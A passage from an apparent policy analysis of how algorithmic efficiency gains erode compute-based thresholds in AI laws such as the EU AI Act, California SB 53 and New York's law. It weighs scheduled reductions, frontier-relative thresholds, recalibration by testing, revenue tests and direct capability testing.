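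A strict cap could hide a new method's value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with large benefits at scale may look ordinary in a small experiment, so researchers who can't run large ones may drop it. The amount of computation that research needs is also rising. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the number of operations grew 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ by 2028. A cap at that level might have some effect by then.

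Barnett's 2026 paper says that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too. It suggests regular interviews with researchers, and notes that few people can advance the leading models, so a state would struggle to recruit them in secret. But a state could refuse to open a classified programme to inspectors, and interviews fail if AI systems do the research. Restricting research is also far more intrusive than counting operations, because it limits what people may investigate and publish.

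### Lowering the number

The simplest fix, which no current law includes, is to write the erosion formula into the rule so that the threshold halves every *h* months. Developers could plan for the reductions, and regulators would not have to justify a lower threshold each year.

Nobody knows *h*, the time it takes for the computation needed for a given capability to halve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a government sets its threshold there and lowers it on the assumption that *h* is eight months. If the computation needed really falls tenfold each year, then after three years the threshold is 4.4 × 10²⁴ and the capability takes 10²³, so the threshold is 44 times too high. If the government instead assumes a tenfold yearly fall and *h* is really eight months, the threshold is 44 times too low and catches many models that pose no such danger.

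Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller developers. By the earlier calculation, a training run at the threshold would cost about $3 million after three years, which a university or a start-up can afford. Reporting duties written for companies with billions in revenue would burden these smaller developers heavily, and a prohibition would be much harder to enforce.

### The pressure to raise it

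Politicians have mostly pushed for higher thresholds instead. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest the classification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

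Raising the threshold over time has a practical case. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would cost about $6 million in three years through cheaper hardware alone. As more models cross the threshold, a regulator with a fixed staff will look less closely at each one. American officials raised their limits on computer exports through the 1990s for a similar reason, as ordinary machines reached those limits.

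But the number of models above a threshold doesn't measure how dangerous they are. At the rate Epoch estimated in 2024, algorithms became about 13 times more efficient in the two and a half years after 2023. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in early 2026 was therefore about as capable as one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶ when the EU chose its threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold would exempt models that would have needed up to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations with 2023 methods. That may be acceptable if experience has shown that the original figure was too cautious, but the growing number of companies that can afford to pass the threshold does not by itself justify raising it.

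### A threshold relative to the frontier

A legislature could define the threshold as a share of the largest known training run, say a tenth. The rule would then cover a few leading developers no matter how much everyone spent, and focus on models whose abilities nobody has seen before. That suits a transparency law, which aims to learn early what the newest models can do.

A relative threshold, which rises with the training computation of the largest models, is the worst option for keeping a fixed capability out of reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about 5 times a year. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2.8 or more each year, the gap between it and the threshold would widen at least 14-fold annually. California's legislature says in its findings, printed in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025),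 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A relative threshold also depends on developers reporting their largest runs truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that Europe and the United States have both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent check.

### Recalibrating with tests

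Al Ramiah and colleagues propose measuring the erosion as it happens. A regulator would choose a broad set of capability tests and a reference level of performance. When a model reached that level with less computation than any earlier one, the regulator would lower the threshold to match. An expert panel could do this. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already change the Act's compute threshold in response to algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

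This avoids having to predict *h*, but the regulator learns about a method that needs less computation only after somebody has used it, so the threshold needs a margin. Over the six months between reviews, the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.7 if *h* is eight months, or 3.2 if it falls tenfold a year. A threshold at a third of the lowest known figure would roughly cover both cases. It would not cover a secret method, and companies often don't publish how much computation they used.

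Tests could also reveal when progress has sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of improvement within two or three months under realistic conditions, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. That is reliable enough to justify calling a meeting of the panel, but not to move a legal threshold automatically.

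### Duties tied to the developer

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. New York's original law instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue, and a revenue test exempts universities and start-ups from the heaviest duties. Large companies can also afford the safety staff needed to comply.

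Revenue is a weak proxy for danger, however. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales falls below the limit, and so does a small group that has fine-tuned a downloaded model. The revenue test also can't stop erosion, because the laws impose the heavier duties only on developers that have large revenue and have also trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. A high-revenue company that reaches the same capability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations escapes those duties.

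The revenue test would do more if it replaced the operation count for the largest companies. They would then owe safety reports on their most capable models, however they had trained them. That would close the gap for perhaps a dozen firms, but everyone else would need a different rule.

### Testing capability directly

Instead of using compute as a proxy, a rule could apply to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in tests. Gupta and Reddie propose that governments define what counts as weaponised AI, then maintain live tests of how well systems perform relevant tasks, taking data and algorithms into account as well as compute. Such tests could catch the small targeting models that no compute threshold covers, and would not burden large models that turned out to be harmless. The AI Act has a limited version of this, since the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than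 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

The main argument against relying on tests alone is that they can come too late. Barnett argues that once there is a model to test, a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, because the files of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. A test after training is early enough for a duty to report or to delay a release, but too late for a prohibition unless the developer also tests saved copies during the run and stops when one gets close to the limit.

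Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. A regulator also has to decide which models to test, and the number of operations is still the easiest way to sort them. If the sorting threshold stays fixed, gains in algorithmic efficiency will erode it too, and a dangerous model trained with few operations may never be tested.

Both American states require a review, but neither review changes the threshold by itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. New York's first report is due in 2028. In the 15 months between California's law and its first review, the computation needed for a fixed capability will have fallen by a factor of almost 4 at Epoch AI's 2024 estimate,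 or almost 18 at its newer one.
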